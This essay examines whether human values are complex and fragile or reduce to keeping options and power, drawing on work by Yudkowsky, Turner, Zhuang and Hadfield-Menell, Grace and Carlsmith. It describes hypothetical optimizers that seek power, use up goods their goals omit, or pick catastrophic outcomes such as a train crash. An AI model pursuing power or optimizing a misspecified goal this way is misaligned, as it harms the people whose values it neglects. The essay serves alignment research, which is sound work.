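# Are human values complex and fragile, or do they reduce to keeping options and power?

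## The question and the ideas behind it

Complexity of value is the claim that what people want for its own sake has no short description. Fragility of value is the claim that strong optimization for a slightly wrong description of human values yields an outcome of little or no worth. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes about the risks of artificial intelligence, defended both in his 2009 essay *Value is Fragile*. He wrote that the future will contain "almost nothing of worth" unless a goal system that reliably inherits the detail of human morals shapes it. Others suspect that human values are simpler than they look. On their account, people like novelty and company because such likings kept their ancestors' options open, and a concern for options might underlie most or all human values. The answer matters to anyone who has to tell a machine what people want, since one underlying value would be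 easier to state than many separate ones.

A short version of the suspicion appears in the comments under *The Catastrophic Convergence Conjecture*, a February 2020 forum post by the AI alignment researcher Alex Turner, writing as TurnTrout (2020). Turner proposed that when a machine's goals differ from ours, disaster tends to follow because gaining power helps with almost any goal. He also quoted Yudkowsky's thought experiment about a mind that shares nearly every human value but lacks boredom, and so replays one highly optimized experience until the end of time. Turner doubted that human goals are that delicate, so long as people keep their power.

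Kaj Sotala, another contributor to the forum, took the doubt further. He suggested that many human values may not be so complicated or fragile, and may instead be connected to what Turner called attainable utility, which is roughly how well an agent could satisfy a given goal from its current position. The endless loop might feel like a catastrophe because looping does nothing to maintain our ability to avoid catastrophes. If so, the mind doesn't need a separate, arbitrary rule to avoid boredom. He also suggested that autonomy, competence and relatedness, which self-determination theory (a psychological account of motivation) considers basic needs that everyone has, could each be a different way of raising attainable utility.

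Turner called the idea intriguing but did not accept it. He did not know whether it meant that our values are simpler than people had thought, or only that the pressures that selected them are simple. These are very different claims, because a simple pressure can produce a complicated creature. Deer and trout both descend from animals that survived and reproduced, but nobody could work out what a trout likes to eat from that fact alone.

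### Means and ends

Turner's hesitation rests on the distinction between terminal values, which a person wants for their own sake, and instrumental values, which a person wants because they help to get something else. Yudkowsky's essay *Terminal Values and Instrumental Values* gives an example. Someone who wants chocolate puts the car keys in their pocket so they can drive to the supermarket. When they hear on the radio that an earthquake has destroyed the supermarket's chocolate, they take the keys out again.

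The story contains a test. If a person would stop wanting something once its consequence was taken away, they wanted it only for that consequence. The test can fail because people are poor judges of their own motives. Yudkowsky notes that "We should ban guns" and "We should save lives" feel alike as moral beliefs, and that a person who wants to ban guns to reduce crime may need a moment to notice that reducing crime is itself a means to human lives and happiness.

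### Three ways to reduce values to options

The claim that human values reduce to keeping options can mean at least three things, and evidence for one is easy to mistake for evidence for the others.

- The origin claim: natural selection favoured many human values because, among our ancestors, those values preserved options.
- The psychological claim: people have one drive, for options, and learn to want everything else as a means to it.
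- The worth claim: options are all that finally matters, whatever people happen to want.

Friendship shows how the origin claim can be true while the psychological and worth claims are false. Suppose, for the sake of argument, that people make friends because ancestors who had friends could get help after a failed hunt or a broken leg, and so left more children. Then the origin claim is true of friendship. But imagine a woman who spends every evening with a dying friend. The friend will never again lend her money or introduce her to anyone, and she could have spent those evenings meeting people who might. If she valued friends only for the options they bring, the diagnosis should have affected her as the radio bulletin affected the shopper, but it did not. She would find it grotesque if someone offered her two healthy acquaintances in exchange. The psychological claim is therefore false of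 her. The worth claim is also false, at least for anyone who thinks those evenings are worth something, because they don't widen what either woman can do afterwards.

Money behaves differently. When a currency collapses, hardly anyone goes on wanting the banknotes.

A defender of the psychological claim could reply that the woman learned long ago that friends are useful, and that her attachment has outlasted its reason, as habits do. People certainly have such shortcuts, but a planner drops a shortcut on noticing that it no longer serves its purpose. As Yudkowsky puts it, nobody who needs to get into a car rips the door off with a steam shovel. The woman stays attached even though she knows full well that nothing further will come of it. It therefore seems more accurate to say that she now wants her friend's company for its own sake, whatever first taught her to want it.

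Still, the kind of mind that the psychological claim describes is not absurd. *Terminal Values and Instrumental Values* points out that a planner who cared only about passing on its genes would eat even without valuing eating separately, because it would work out that it had to. One can imagine a similar creature that cared only about keeping its options open, but whether humans are such creatures is an empirical question.

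One way of defending the claim, however, makes it impossible to disprove. Yudkowsky describes a philosopher who holds that a mother helps her son only for the sake of her own happiness. Someone objects that she might die pushing him out of the path of a truck. The philosopher replies that she still acted from the importance she attached to that decision. The philosopher's original claim was about which outcomes she wanted, and it could have been wrong. The reply means only that she ranked her chosen action highest, which is true of anyone who chooses anything. Someone who insists that the woman at the bedside must somehow be keeping open the options she cares about is also replacing a claim that could be wrong with one that is true of every choice.

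Of the three claims, only the psychological one would refute complexity of value if it were true, because people would then want only one thing for its own sake. The origin claim doesn't change how many things people want for their own sake. The worth claim is an ethical one, and someone could hold it while granting that human wants are very complex.

Sotala's comment does not fit neatly under any one of them. His rejection of an arbitrary entry for boredom sounds like a claim about psychology. But he adds that our motivations optimize for attainable utility "among other things", and that this may not be what the values feel like from the inside, which is closer to a claim about function and origin. Turner's reply also leans toward function and origin. He thinks it plausible that people have heuristics which, all else equal, push them to maintain or increase their power. He also cites the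 behavioral empowerment hypothesis, which says that evolution produces organisms that, in the absence of specific goals, behave *as if* they were maximizing their influence over what they will later observe. Because the hypothesis is about behavior, it leaves open what the organisms want.

In the same comment, Turner discusses a bolder proposal from physics, that intelligent behaviour results from "causal entropic forces". These forces are supposed to drive a system toward the states that leave the most options for future change, much as a particle in a box would move to the centre, from which it can go in any direction. Turner thinks this is backwards, and that intelligent agents often keep their options open because options are useful for the goals they already have. If he is right, seeing someone keep their options open tells us very little about their goals.

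### Utility, maximizers and the future

The rest of the vocabulary comes from decision theory and from reinforcement learning, the branch of AI in which a program learns by collecting numerical rewards. A utility function is a rule that gives each outcome a number, higher for outcomes the agent prefers. The lecture notes *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice* use "utility" for the extent to which an agent wants an outcome, though many writers use it for welfare or pleasure, which can cause misunderstanding. As the notes point out, the theory that people only ever want their own well-being needs data and argument, and a definition of utility cannot establish it. The same is true of the theory that people only ever want options.

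In Yudkowsky's example, a utility function assigns 1 to the outcome where a sister with pneumonia lives and 0 to the outcome where she dies. She has a 0.9 chance of living with penicillin and a 0.3 chance without it. An action's expected utility is the sum of each possible outcome's utility multiplied by its probability, so giving penicillin has an expected utility of 0.9 and withholding it 0.3. The utility function doesn't include penicillin, which is valuable only because it makes her more likely to live. If the drug turned out to cause pneumonia, it would lose that value, but the utility function would stay the same.

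A maximizer is an agent that always takes the action with the highest expected utility. The standard example is the paperclip maximizer, an imaginary machine whose utility function counts only paperclips. It would melt down a hospital for wire if that meant more paperclips, without any ill will toward the patients. The example shows that an intelligent agent need not share human values, but not that those values are complicated. The essay *Complexity of value* observes that if the right goal were scarcely harder to encode than a simple one such as making diamonds, building a machine that does the right thing might not be especially hard.

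Most agents in this literature also discount the future, meaning that they give later rewards less weight than earlier ones. The usual device is a number between 0 and 1, the discount rate, and a reward that lies some number of steps away is multiplied by that rate once for each step. At a rate of 0.9 a reward ten steps off keeps about 35 percent of its weight; at 0.5 it keeps about a tenth of one percent. (Economists use the same phrase the other way round, so that a high rate means impatience.)

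Whether an agent has reason to keep its options open depends on how much it discounts future rewards. *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (Turner, Smith and colleagues, 2019) describes a small artificial world in which an agent stands at a fork, and the road to the right leads to more possibilities than the road to the left. Each place in this world has a reward drawn independently from the same distribution. At a discount rate of 0, the agent considers only the next reward, so the extra possibilities on the right don't matter and the two roads are equally likely to be the better choice. Rational agents therefore don't all have to care about keeping options open, and any theory that makes this the root of human values has to assume that humans have some patience.

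An agent's attainable utility for a goal is the total discounted reward it could expect if it acted as well as possible from its present position. The agent has a separate attainable utility for each goal, including goals it does not hold. Suppose that reaching the airport is worth 1 and that each hour's delay multiplies the value by 0.9. A traveller one hour away has an attainable utility of 0.9 for that goal. If she goes hiking and ends up four hours away, it drops to about 0.66, while her attainable utility for standing on a summit rises.

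So goals can compete, but they can also become easier or harder to achieve together, and talk of "options in general" makes sense only to the extent that they do. Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019), in *Conservative Agency*, looked for this in simple grid worlds, where an agent had to reach a target square without causing damage, such as pushing a crate irretrievably into a corner. The agent was not told what counted as damage, but was penalized whenever an action changed its attainable utility for a set of randomly generated goals, compared with doing nothing. If attainable utilities for different goals were unrelated, it should take an enormous number of random goals before one happened to resemble "do no damage", but five were enough. The result comes from tiny worlds and does not concern anyone's motives, but it supports the idea that some actions put many goals out of reach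 at once.

Turner and colleagues use "power" to mean the ability to achieve a wide range of goals. Money gives a person power in this sense, and physical restraint takes it away. A paperclip maximizer would also want money, and would have as much reason as any human to avoid restraint. This is awkward for the worth claim, because if options are all that finally matters, it is hard to say what is wrong with a galaxy in which the paperclip maximizer has a vast range of options and uses them all to make paperclips. A defender of the claim could specify whose options count, but the theory would then depend on something besides options.

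### Complexity and fragility are separate claims

LessWrong's *Complexity of value*, the forum's reference entry on the subject, treats complexity and fragility as separate claims, though people often mention them together. Complexity means that human values have high Kolmogorov complexity: even the shortest computer program that would produce them is long. Fragility means that if even a few of the rules behind our values went missing, most of us might find the outcome unacceptable. The entry compares this to getting nine of the ten digits right in a friend's telephone number, which does not reach someone 90 percent similar to the friend.

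A telephone number is ten digits long. It is about as simple as a useful description can be, and it is completely fragile.

Values could also be complex without being fragile. If the worth of a future were the sum of two hundred equally weighted goods, listing them would take pages. But a powerful optimizer working from a list with one good missing would, at worst, eliminate that good and deliver the other 199. If worth were instead freedom multiplied by happiness, four words would describe it, but an optimizer given only happiness as its goal might let freedom fall to zero, making the whole product zero. In these examples, fragility depends more on how the goods combine than on how many there are.

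Successfully reducing human values to keeping options would therefore show that they are not complex, but it would leave open whether they are fragile. Whoever wrote down the short formula would still have to specify whose options count and how heavily to discount the future, and could get either wrong. A machine that kept every possible option open for itself would be following a nearly correct formula, yet it could leave people with few options.

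## Why human values are said to be complex

### One criterion, many drives

The main argument for complexity starts with evolution. Yudkowsky made it in his 2007 essay *Thou Art Godshatter*, where "godshatter" means what remains when a single purpose splinters into many. Natural selection, he points out, has only one criterion, which biologists call inclusive genetic fitness. A gene spreads if it leaves more copies of itself than its rivals do, counting the copies in relatives. Even steel skin would not spread through a species if it cut reproduction by one percent.

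Humans are very unlike the animals one might expect such a process to produce, which would want to leave copies of their genes and want everything else only as a means to that. Yudkowsky grants that such a creature is possible in principle. It would have no interest in sex with contraception and would give up sweets as soon as they harmed its chances of reproducing. A grandmother would look after her grandchildren until she used more of the family's resources than she contributed, and then kill herself. He also answers the objection that such a creature would lack curiosity and so miss useful things it had no particular reason to look for. If idle investigation tends to turn up useful things, a planner who knew that would investigate idly.

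Evolution did not produce an animal that chooses its actions by calculating which will leave the most offspring, because no animal could have done the calculations. People have had the concept of natural selection for less than two hundred years, and biologists took much longer to understand why, for example, helping a stranger who may return the favour can increase an animal's own reproductive success. An animal that finds an apple in autumn cannot work out that the sugar will become fat, which will get it through the winter and let it mate in spring. Selection instead favoured brains that made eating something sweet immediately rewarding. The reward came soon enough after the behaviour for the animal to learn from it, and over many generations animals with such brains left more offspring.

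A taste for sugar solves only one problem. Animals also had to build nests, drive off rivals, help their siblings and find mates, and our own ancestors had to form alliances and win arguments. Each of these came to have its own reward. When our ancestors began to reason about distant consequences, they used that reasoning to get the things they already found rewarding. Evolution works by small steps, and adding a planner to existing rewards was a much smaller step than replacing them all with a concept of fitness.

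Contraception shows that people's desire for sex isn't derived from a desire for children. A couple who use a condom don't expect to conceive. If they wanted sex only as a means to having children, this would put them off, just as news of the earthquake put the shopper off driving to the supermarket. They still want it, even though selection made their ancestors enjoy sex because it led to reproduction.

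The godshatter argument is convincing that people did not inherit reproduction as their one goal, but it is weaker as an argument for complexity. It shows that people have several separate drives, but Yudkowsky's "thousand shards of desire" is a figure of speech, and a dozen drives would fit the argument equally well. Selection also sometimes produces something general. Our ancestors needed to reason about where to find fruit trees, how to avoid poisonous snakes and who was plotting against them, and the same ability let their descendants discover general relativity. This is probably because good reasoning has a fairly simple core, which is to prefer hypotheses that are simple and match the evidence. Defenders of complexity hold that values have no such core. A drive to keep options open could be one, and the godshatter argument alone cannot rule it out.

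### Frankena's list and the search for a better route

People also seem to want many different things when one simply asks what they want. In 1973 the philosopher William Frankena drew up one of the most comprehensive lists of things that people value for their own sake, which appears in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Intrinsic vs. Extrinsic Value* (2002). Slightly shortened, it runs:

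- life, consciousness, activity, health and strength
- pleasure, happiness and contentment
- truth, knowledge, understanding and wisdom
- beauty and aesthetic experience
- virtue, love, friendship and cooperation
- a just distribution of goods and evils, and harmony in one's own life
- power, achievement, self-expression and freedom
- peace and security, but also adventure and novelty
- a good reputation

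The list includes power and freedom, but also some twenty other things, which anyone who thinks people want only options has to explain away. The usual argument is that people pursue one item to get another. For instance, freedom makes people happier, so perhaps they want it only for the sake of happiness.

Defenders of complexity test claims that people want A only to get B by looking for something else that produces more B. If such a claim is true, people should be willing to give up A for the alternative. Imagine a machine whose only goal is the happiness of the residents of a care home. Letting them choose when to get up raises their happiness from six to seven out of ten. If the machine controls only the timetable, it will give them the choice, and an observer might conclude that it respects their freedom. Now suppose it can also adjust their brains to keep everyone at ten. Choosing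 when to get up then adds nothing to their happiness. If a few residents would use their freedom to refuse the adjustment, the machine has a reason to take that freedom away.

Most people would find this care home horrifying, although everyone in it is as happy as can be. That suggests they value freedom for more than the happiness it brings. This is easy to miss because in ordinary life freedom and happiness often rise together, and nobody can push one to its limit.

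In his talk *Intrinsic Values*, Greenberg (2018) reported a survey about 60 things that people might value for their own sake. In his American sample, 74 percent said they valued their own happiness in this way, 63 percent being loved, and 57 percent people's freedom to pursue what they choose. He urged great caution about the figures because people easily get the question wrong. For example, someone may think they value gold coins for their own sake because they have overlooked something they want to do with them. Some of the roughly one quarter who did not count their own happiness may have misunderstood the question.

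Greenberg also noticed people making the opposite mistake. Some say they build friendships because friends help them improve the world, or that they have fun to avoid burning out. He suspects they have several values but feel only one is respectable, so they describe the others as means to it.

### What the length measures

Complexity here means the length of the shortest program that would produce something, so a long list can be simple. Switching programming languages changes that length by at most a fixed amount, because one can add a translator from one language to the other. Frankena's list would be simple if a single short rule generated every entry.

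Conversely, a single value can need a long description. If you try to explain to a machine what sort of happiness is worth having, it might first propose filling the universe with tiny learning programs that receive high rewards. When you reject that, it might propose a human brain with a wire in its pleasure centre, and then a person living in a perfect simulation. If you say that people's relationships should be with real people, it might ask what makes a relationship good. Your earlier answers never settle the next question, so the description keeps growing.

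Some descriptions of human values are short only because they leave out detail that has to come from somewhere else. "Do whatever people want" is four words long, but a machine can follow it only by studying people, who supply the missing detail. The complexity claim therefore concerns a machine that has to be complete when its makers finish it and cannot learn more from people. There may also be a short program that re-runs evolution until a species like ours appears and then reports what that species wants. Nobody could use this kind of short description, because running the program would take an absurd amount of computing power and would create and discard billions of thinking beings.

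A counting argument also gives reason to doubt that human values have a short description. Programs of 990 bits can specify at most one in 1,024 of the possible 1,000-bit strings, so most strings have no description even slightly shorter than they are. If human values were like a string picked at random, we should expect every attempt to compress them to fail. But treating them as random assumes much of what is in dispute. Evolution did not pick our values at random, and much of mathematics looks intricate but follows from a few rules. The argument is a good reason to distrust any particular formula proposed without evidence, but it does not show how much structure human values have.

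### Built-in rewards and learned values

The length of the description also depends on whether it covers the reward system a baby has at birth or the values an adult ends up with. Genes build in certain rewards and penalties, such as the taste of sugar and pain, which this literature calls innate drives. An adult's values come from those drives together with decades of learning and culture. Babies blink from birth, for example, but they don't fear death in the abstract or want dollar bills.

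Steven Byrnes and Jacob Cannell, who both write about the brain and AI safety, disagree about whether humans have many innate drives, as Byrnes thinks, or few, as Cannell does. Yet when Byrnes suggested that a full description of the human reward system would take thousands of lines of pseudocode (a program written in outline for people to read), Cannell replied that this sounded reasonable. The figure is a guess, since nobody has written the description. If it is roughly right, even the innate part of human values is far too long to fit in a one-line formula such as "keep your options open". A few thousand lines is still a small program, though, and a handful of engineers could write it if they knew what it should contain.

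That would not give them a description of any adult's values. Byrnes mentions evidence that the human brainstem has an innate face detector, which responds to three dark blobs arranged in a rough triangle. A father's love for his daughter may owe something to this detector, but nobody could work out from it whom he loves or what he would do for her.

One contributor to LessWrong thinks that people overestimate the complexity of values because they count both the machinery that forms values and the experience it learns from. On this view, experience accounts for 90 to 99 percent or more of the total. The contributor argues by analogy with AI training, where the data often matters more than the design of the program. The percentages are an impression, and the analogy may not hold for brains. But the distinction is useful because a long description of an adult's values does not imply a long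 list of innate drives.

Only some learned details belong in a description of a person's values. Suppose a man loves the dumplings his grandmother makes. If another dish would comfort him just as well, the dumplings are only a means to comfort, and a description of what he wants for its own sake can leave them out. But he would not accept a different old woman who comforted him equally well, so the description has to include his grandmother, even though he had to learn who she was. To that extent, the complexity of an adult's values is real, whatever its source.

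### One-value theories and the experience machine

Philosophers have tried to reduce all values to a single one for more than two thousand years. The best-known attempt is hedonism, the view that only pleasure is good and only pain is bad for its own sake. Epicurus held it, and Jeremy Bentham, John Stuart Mill and Henry Sidgwick developed it. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, most philosophers who have asked what is valuable for its own sake have not been hedonists. G. E. Moore objected that a hedonist must prefer a world with pleasure but no knowledge, love, beauty or virtue to a world with all of these and very slightly less pleasure, a preference he thought absurd.

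Value monists, such as hedonists, think there is only one ultimate value, while value pluralists think there are several. The philosopher Blum writes that monism predominated through most of the history of philosophy but has few contemporary defenders. Not every monist thinks that values are simple. *Value Pluralism* (2006), in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, explains that Moore believed in a single property of goodness that many different things possess. A machine that had to produce good things would still need a list of them. Other theories have one value only in name, since "well-being" may just be a word for health, pleasure, achievement and so on. Even pleasure may not be a single thing. Mill ranked intellectual pleasures above bodily ones, whatever their amounts, and some readers take him to have had two values.

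Pluralists also appeal to regret. Someone who takes twenty dollars instead of ten has nothing to regret. But a woman who turns down a job abroad to look after her father may regret the job for years while still certain that she chose rightly. The philosophers Michael Stocker and Bernard Williams argued that such regret can be rational. It would be hard to understand if the job had offered only less of what she gained by staying, rather than something different in kind.

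Monists have a good reply to the complaint that life does not feel as though it has only one value. A person who calculated the pleasure in every choice would probably enjoy life less, so a sensible hedonist would advise people to care directly about their friends and their work. We would therefore experience many values even if only pleasure ultimately mattered. This reply defends hedonism as a theory of what is worth having, but it doesn't show that people want only pleasure. If people take the hedonist's advice, they will want many other things for their own sake.

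Robert Nozick's experience machine, a thought experiment from 1974, comes closer to testing what people want. The machine can give you any experience you like, such as writing a great poem or loving someone who loves you back. Once inside, you won't remember plugging in. Everyone else can plug in too, so nobody needs you to stay behind. In Nozick's 1989 version, the choice is for the rest of your life. A person who wanted only pleasant experiences should plug in.

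Most people refuse to enter Nozick's experience machine. Weijers (2013), in *Nozick's experience machine is dead, long live the experience machine!*, gave the scenario to students in New Zealand, and 66 of 79 preferred reality. Philosophers answer similarly. In PhilPeople's *Survey Results* from 2020, about 77 percent of 1,642 respondents would not enter or leaned that way, and about 13 percent would. Many philosophers took these reactions as decisive against hedonism. They argued that the best explanation of why so many people care about reality is that it has value of its own.

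A rival explanation is that people prefer whatever situation they are already in. De Brigard (2010), in *If you like it, does it matter if it's real?*, reversed the scenario by telling people they were already in a machine and asking whether they wanted to leave. In one version, which De Brigard called the negative scenario, only 3 of 24 chose reality. Because the sample was tiny and the scenario was negative, this result doesn't show that a preference for the familiar explains the whole difference from Nozick's case. Weijers makes a similar point, since the two groups of students also differed in other ways.

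Weijers then tried to remove the bias by asking students what would be best for a stranger who had already spent half his life in the machine. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Experience Machine*, 55 percent chose the machine. Other biases may also have affected the original answers. About a third of the students who refused Nozick's offer seemed to reject the terms of the story, for instance by worrying that the machine might break down. In an experiment by Frank Hindriks and Igor Douven, replacing the machine with a pill raised the share who chose pleasure from 29 to 53 percent. But the pill changes only how people feel and leaves them in touch with the world, so they give up much less by taking it.

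Another approach is to compare two lives that feel exactly the same, one real and one in the machine. Since the pleasure is equal, a hedonist has to call the lives equally good. More than 90 percent of the people Rowland surveyed in 2017 said that a stranger should choose the real life, but they were not given the option to call the two equal, as a hedonist would. The philosophers Katarzyna de Lazari-Radek and Peter Singer add that the real life does some good for others, so people may prefer it for moral reasons even if it is no better for the person living it.

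Weijers concludes that his less biased scenario gives no strong evidence for or against theories on which only experiences matter to well-being. That seems right, and it removes an argument against such theories that many had considered decisive. It gives less support to the idea that people want only one thing. Even in his scenario, 45 percent chose reality for the stranger. A person who turns down a lifetime of bliss because they would rather stay where they are is not pursuing pleasure. One can call this a bias, but that means it is a preference they would give up if they thought more clearly.

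### Whether reflection would simplify values

A debate on LessWrong about simplicity of value took up this possibility. The contributor who opened it granted that our apparent values are complex and that evolution explains why, but suggested that our actual values may be the ones we would still endorse after careful reflection, and that we might discard most of the rest as mere behaviour. Nobody thinks that a person with Tourette syndrome values the words they shout involuntarily, so a description of their values should leave the shouting out, even though a description of their brain has to include it. The godshatter argument doesn't show how many of our other apparent values are like this. LessWrong's reference entry makes a related concession, that the values which matter morally might be a manageable subset of everything people value.

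Other contributors doubted that people would discard so much. One asked whether the person who opened the discussion would give up sympathy for others after enough thought, who replied that on long reflection it became unclear why one should keep it. Few people would give that answer. The exchange also showed a problem with appealing to reflection, since the result depends on where a person starts. Two people may both reflect carefully and end up with very different values, because someone who distrusts simple theories will protect attachments that someone who finds such theories beautiful will let go.

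So reflection might leave some people with simple values, and the evolutionary argument doesn't prove them wrong. But to describe their values fully, people who arrive at "maximize happiness" still have to decide whether two identical copies of a happy mind count twice, whether a program becomes happier when a number in its memory gets larger, and whether to maximize total or average happiness. The answers might fit on a few pages, which would still be much shorter than a full account of everything on Frankena's list.

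## When leaving out one value ruins the outcome

The mind without boredom is one of three imaginary minds in *Value is Fragile*, each of which has almost all human values but lacks one. The second knows which feelings people enjoy most, but not that those feelings ought to be about something real. It feels that it has found the perfect lover or helped a friend when it has done neither. The third makes real discoveries, but it isn't conscious, so nobody enjoys them. Yudkowsky admits he isn't sure whether the third mind is possible.

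He thinks the future would be worth nothing in each case, even though the mind got nearly everything right. He writes that "not every single blow will shatter all value," but more than one would. For example, a future in which nobody could taste cinnamon would presumably be only slightly worse. He also doesn't insist that the future resemble the present. He would be happy with strange beings who trade goods we can't imagine and have aims we can't follow. He worries about a future that is dull and stays dull because no powerful agent in it wants anything better.

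The most convincing of the three examples is the universe with nobody in it to experience anything, since few people would see much point in it. The other two are more open to dispute. More than half of the students in Weijers's less biased scenario chose the experience machine for a stranger, so they almost certainly didn't think the stranger's life there would be worthless. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith has friends who would be content for the best experiences to repeat forever, or to take place inside such machines, so the first two futures are good by their values.

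### Why an optimizer uses up what it doesn't count

Suppose songbirds nest in a hedge on a farm. The farmer likes the birds, but has given the machine that runs the farm a single goal, to grow as much wheat as possible. If the machine can only choose when to sow, the birds are safe. But if it can also redesign the fields, it will pull up the hedge to plant wheat in the good soil there, because its goal gives it no reason to leave the birds any land.

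Turner argues similarly that making the world even tolerable by human standards takes resources, and that an agent with almost any other goal would do better to spend them on something else.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021) turned this kind of argument into a theorem in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*. They describe the world as a list of attributes, which on the farm would include the amount of wheat and the number of birds. They assume that people are better off whenever one attribute rises and the rest stay the same. Resources are limited, so beyond some point no attribute can rise unless another falls. Each attribute also has a lowest possible level. The designer gives the machine a goal that counts only some of the attributes, and the machine keeps changing the world to raise its score, which either reaches a maximum or rises without limit.

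The first result is that if the world settles into a final state, every attribute missing from the goal ends up at its lowest possible value. If a few birds were left, the machine could still raise its score by removing one and using the land to grow a little more wheat, so the state wouldn't be final.

This need not be a disaster, because the floor may be high enough to live with. The second result gives the conditions under which it is a disaster. Roughly, any large enough change to the world must be either impossible or undesirable. (In mathematical terms, for every level of utility, the feasible states that reach at least that level form a closed and bounded set.) If this holds and an omitted attribute can fall far enough, the machine will push people's utility below any given level, whichever attributes the designer left out. If it doesn't hold, there is at least one incomplete goal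 for which this outcome isn't guaranteed.

Diminishing returns are one reason the condition might hold. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell compare how much people gain from a little more of an attribute with how much of the limited resources that increase uses. The condition holds if this ratio shrinks towards zero as the attribute grows, provided that benefits and costs each add up separately across attributes and the extra cost never becomes negligible. For example, a student who gives up an hour's sleep to revise may do better in her exam, but a machine that maximised only her hours of revision would keep cutting her sleep until she had none.

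Their worked example is a system that ranks content for a website's users. Its designers care about advertising revenue, the quality of users' engagement, the diversity of the content and the well-being of the community, and overall value is the sum of the four. Users' attention is limited, so the squares of the four numbers can add up to at most 100. The designers count only revenue and engagement, which are easier to measure. As the system increases those two, overall value rises at first, then levels off and ends below where it started.

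How bad this is depends on how low diversity and well-being can fall. The best arrangement sets all four attributes at 5, for a total of 20. If diversity and well-being can't drop below zero, the system ends with about 7.1 each for revenue and engagement, a total of 14.1. That is a substantial loss, but the outcome would be ruinous only if the community's well-being could fall far below zero.

### A budget split among ten goods

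A simpler calculation separates the effect of the floor from the effect of how goods combine. Suppose an optimizer divides a budget of 1 among ten goods, but its designers left one good out of its goal. Suppose also that the outcome's value is the sum of the square roots of the ten amounts, so that each good has diminishing returns. The best plan gives every good 0.1, for a total of ten times the square root of 0.1, or 3.16. The flawed optimizer gives the omitted good nothing and the other nine 1/9 each. Since the square root of 1/9 is 1/3, the total is 3.00, about 95 percent of the best plan's value.

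Now suppose the value is the product of the ten amounts. The flawed optimizer divides the budget the same way, but one of the amounts is zero, so the product is zero.

If the values of different goods are added together, leaving one out matters less as the list gets longer. Leaving out one of two goods loses 29 percent of the total value, while leaving out one of a hundred loses half of one percent. But if the values are multiplied, leaving out any one good loses all the value, however long the list is.

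Either result can change depending on how low the neglected good can fall. If a law that the optimizer can't break keeps the tenth good from falling below 0.05, about 81 percent of the product remains. A sum offers no protection if neglect can turn a good into a serious harm. For example, if the tenth good is workplace safety and the injuries from neglecting it count for −50, the total is −47.

The floor matters as well as the way goods combine. Human values seem to combine partly as a product and partly as a sum. Consciousness looks like a factor in the product, because without it nothing else seems to count for much, while the taste of cinnamon looks like one term in a long sum. If that is right, Yudkowsky can be correct both that leaving out some values ruins the outcome and that leaving out others does not.

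### Goals that leave nothing out

A goal that responds to everything people care about can still be wrong if it does so in too simple a way. *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment* (Cross, Cymbalista and colleagues, 2026) takes up Neth's objection that Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell consider only goals with something missing.

One example is a machine that buys ingredients for a restaurant on a fixed budget. Its objective includes both the number of meals and customer satisfaction, which are all the owners care about in the example. The owners want a reasonable balance between the two. But if the objective gives too much weight to the number of meals, the machine may buy the cheapest ingredients it can find and sacrifice satisfaction completely.

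In general, every arrangement in which no attribute can rise without another falling is the best possible outcome for some goal that counts all the attributes. Optimizing such a goal can therefore, in the worst case, reduce human value to the level of the worst of these arrangements. For the ten goods and a product, that level is zero, because one way of spending the whole budget is to give some good nothing. For the ten goods and a sum, it is 1 rather than 3.16. This happens if the optimizer ignores diminishing returns, gives one good slightly more weight than the others and spends everything on it. In the example with the sum, getting the weights wrong does far more damage than leaving a good out.

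Cross and colleagues also considered machines whose values match people's for nearly every possible outcome. Two trains approach a junction with two switches, so there are four ways to set them. People give a value of 0.9 to letting both trains go straight, 0.7 or 0.4 to making only one turn, depending on which, and 0 to making both turn, which makes them crash. The machine's values are the same for the first three settings, but it gives the crash a value of 1. A strong optimizer with those values will choose the crash every time. With ten switches there would be 1,024 settings, and a machine's values could match people's for 1,023 of them and it would still choose the one that kills everybody.

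This explains why a high rate of agreement offers so little protection. An optimizer searches for the setting with the highest score, so if it badly overrates a bad outcome, it will find that one. If settings were instead chosen at random, a machine that misjudged one in 1,024 would rarely do any harm.

The proofs show that such goals exist and can pass a test of agreement, but they don't show that training is likely to produce them. The harmful goals in the proofs are also rather unnatural, since they match human values almost everywhere but have a sudden spike in value at a terrible outcome.

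People are fairly safe if the machine's valuation is close to theirs for every possible outcome. Suppose it is never off by more than 0.01. At worst, the machine overrates the outcome it picks by 0.01 and underrates the best one by 0.01, so people lose at most 0.02. Whether human values are fragile therefore depends partly on what "slightly wrong" means. A description of those values that is right about almost every outcome can still be disastrous if it is badly wrong about a few. It is much harder to guarantee that the errors are small everywhere, because nobody can check a machine's judgement of every possible outcome.

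Carlsmith gives the more general argument that people usually have in mind. It is a version of Goodhart's law, which holds that a measure that tracks a goal stops tracking it when someone optimizes hard for the measure. A slightly wrong utility function may rise and fall with the right one in familiar situations, but a powerful optimizer searches a far larger range of possibilities, where the two may no longer be related. If so, the highest possible score on the wrong function is no evidence that an outcome is good, and the outcome is probably as worthless as a random arrangement of matter.

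Carlsmith doesn't think this is conclusive, because someone still has to explain when and why the two functions diverge. The theorems give part of the explanation. The functions diverge when the optimizer can trade away something people need or reach an outcome that its makers never checked.

### How delicate human goals are

Turner thinks that human goals are not delicate because much of what we value adds up over space and time. He contrasts us with an imaginary agent that finds value only in universes where nobody has ever tied a shoe, so a single shoe tied in prehistory would leave it with nothing to value. If human values were like that, news of one ancient event could partly ruin the universe for us forever, which he finds unrealistic. When something bad happens in one place, people can usually make things better somewhere else.

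One reader of Turner's post replied that people do feel this way about events like the Holocaust, which may be so bad that no later good could outweigh them. That may be true, but it is compatible with his view, because a sum can include a very large negative number and still be improved by anything good that happens afterwards.

A better reply is that adding up value across space doesn't help if the same mistake happens everywhere. Suppose an optimizer fills a billion planets with busy cities and leaves consciousness out of all of them. If each planet is worth nothing, the total is also nothing. Turner's argument works well against accidents that affect only one place, but Yudkowsky is worried about an error in the goal that shapes the whole future. Turner also assumes that people still have the power to improve things, while the minds in Yudkowsky's examples have taken over that role.

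The AI researcher Katja Grace questioned fragility more directly in her 2019 essay *But exactly how complex and fragile?* She doubted that any difference between a description of what is good and what is really good would lose everything. She has also pointed out, as Carlsmith notes, that Yudkowsky's three examples are very specific ways of being slightly wrong. Each removes an entire value, chosen because its absence would be terrible, so the examples don't show that an ordinary small error would be as bad. Yudkowsky has elsewhere made the broader claim that randomly changing an exact 1,000-byte description of worthwhile happiness would rapidly reduce the value of the result. This can't be tested because nobody has such a description.

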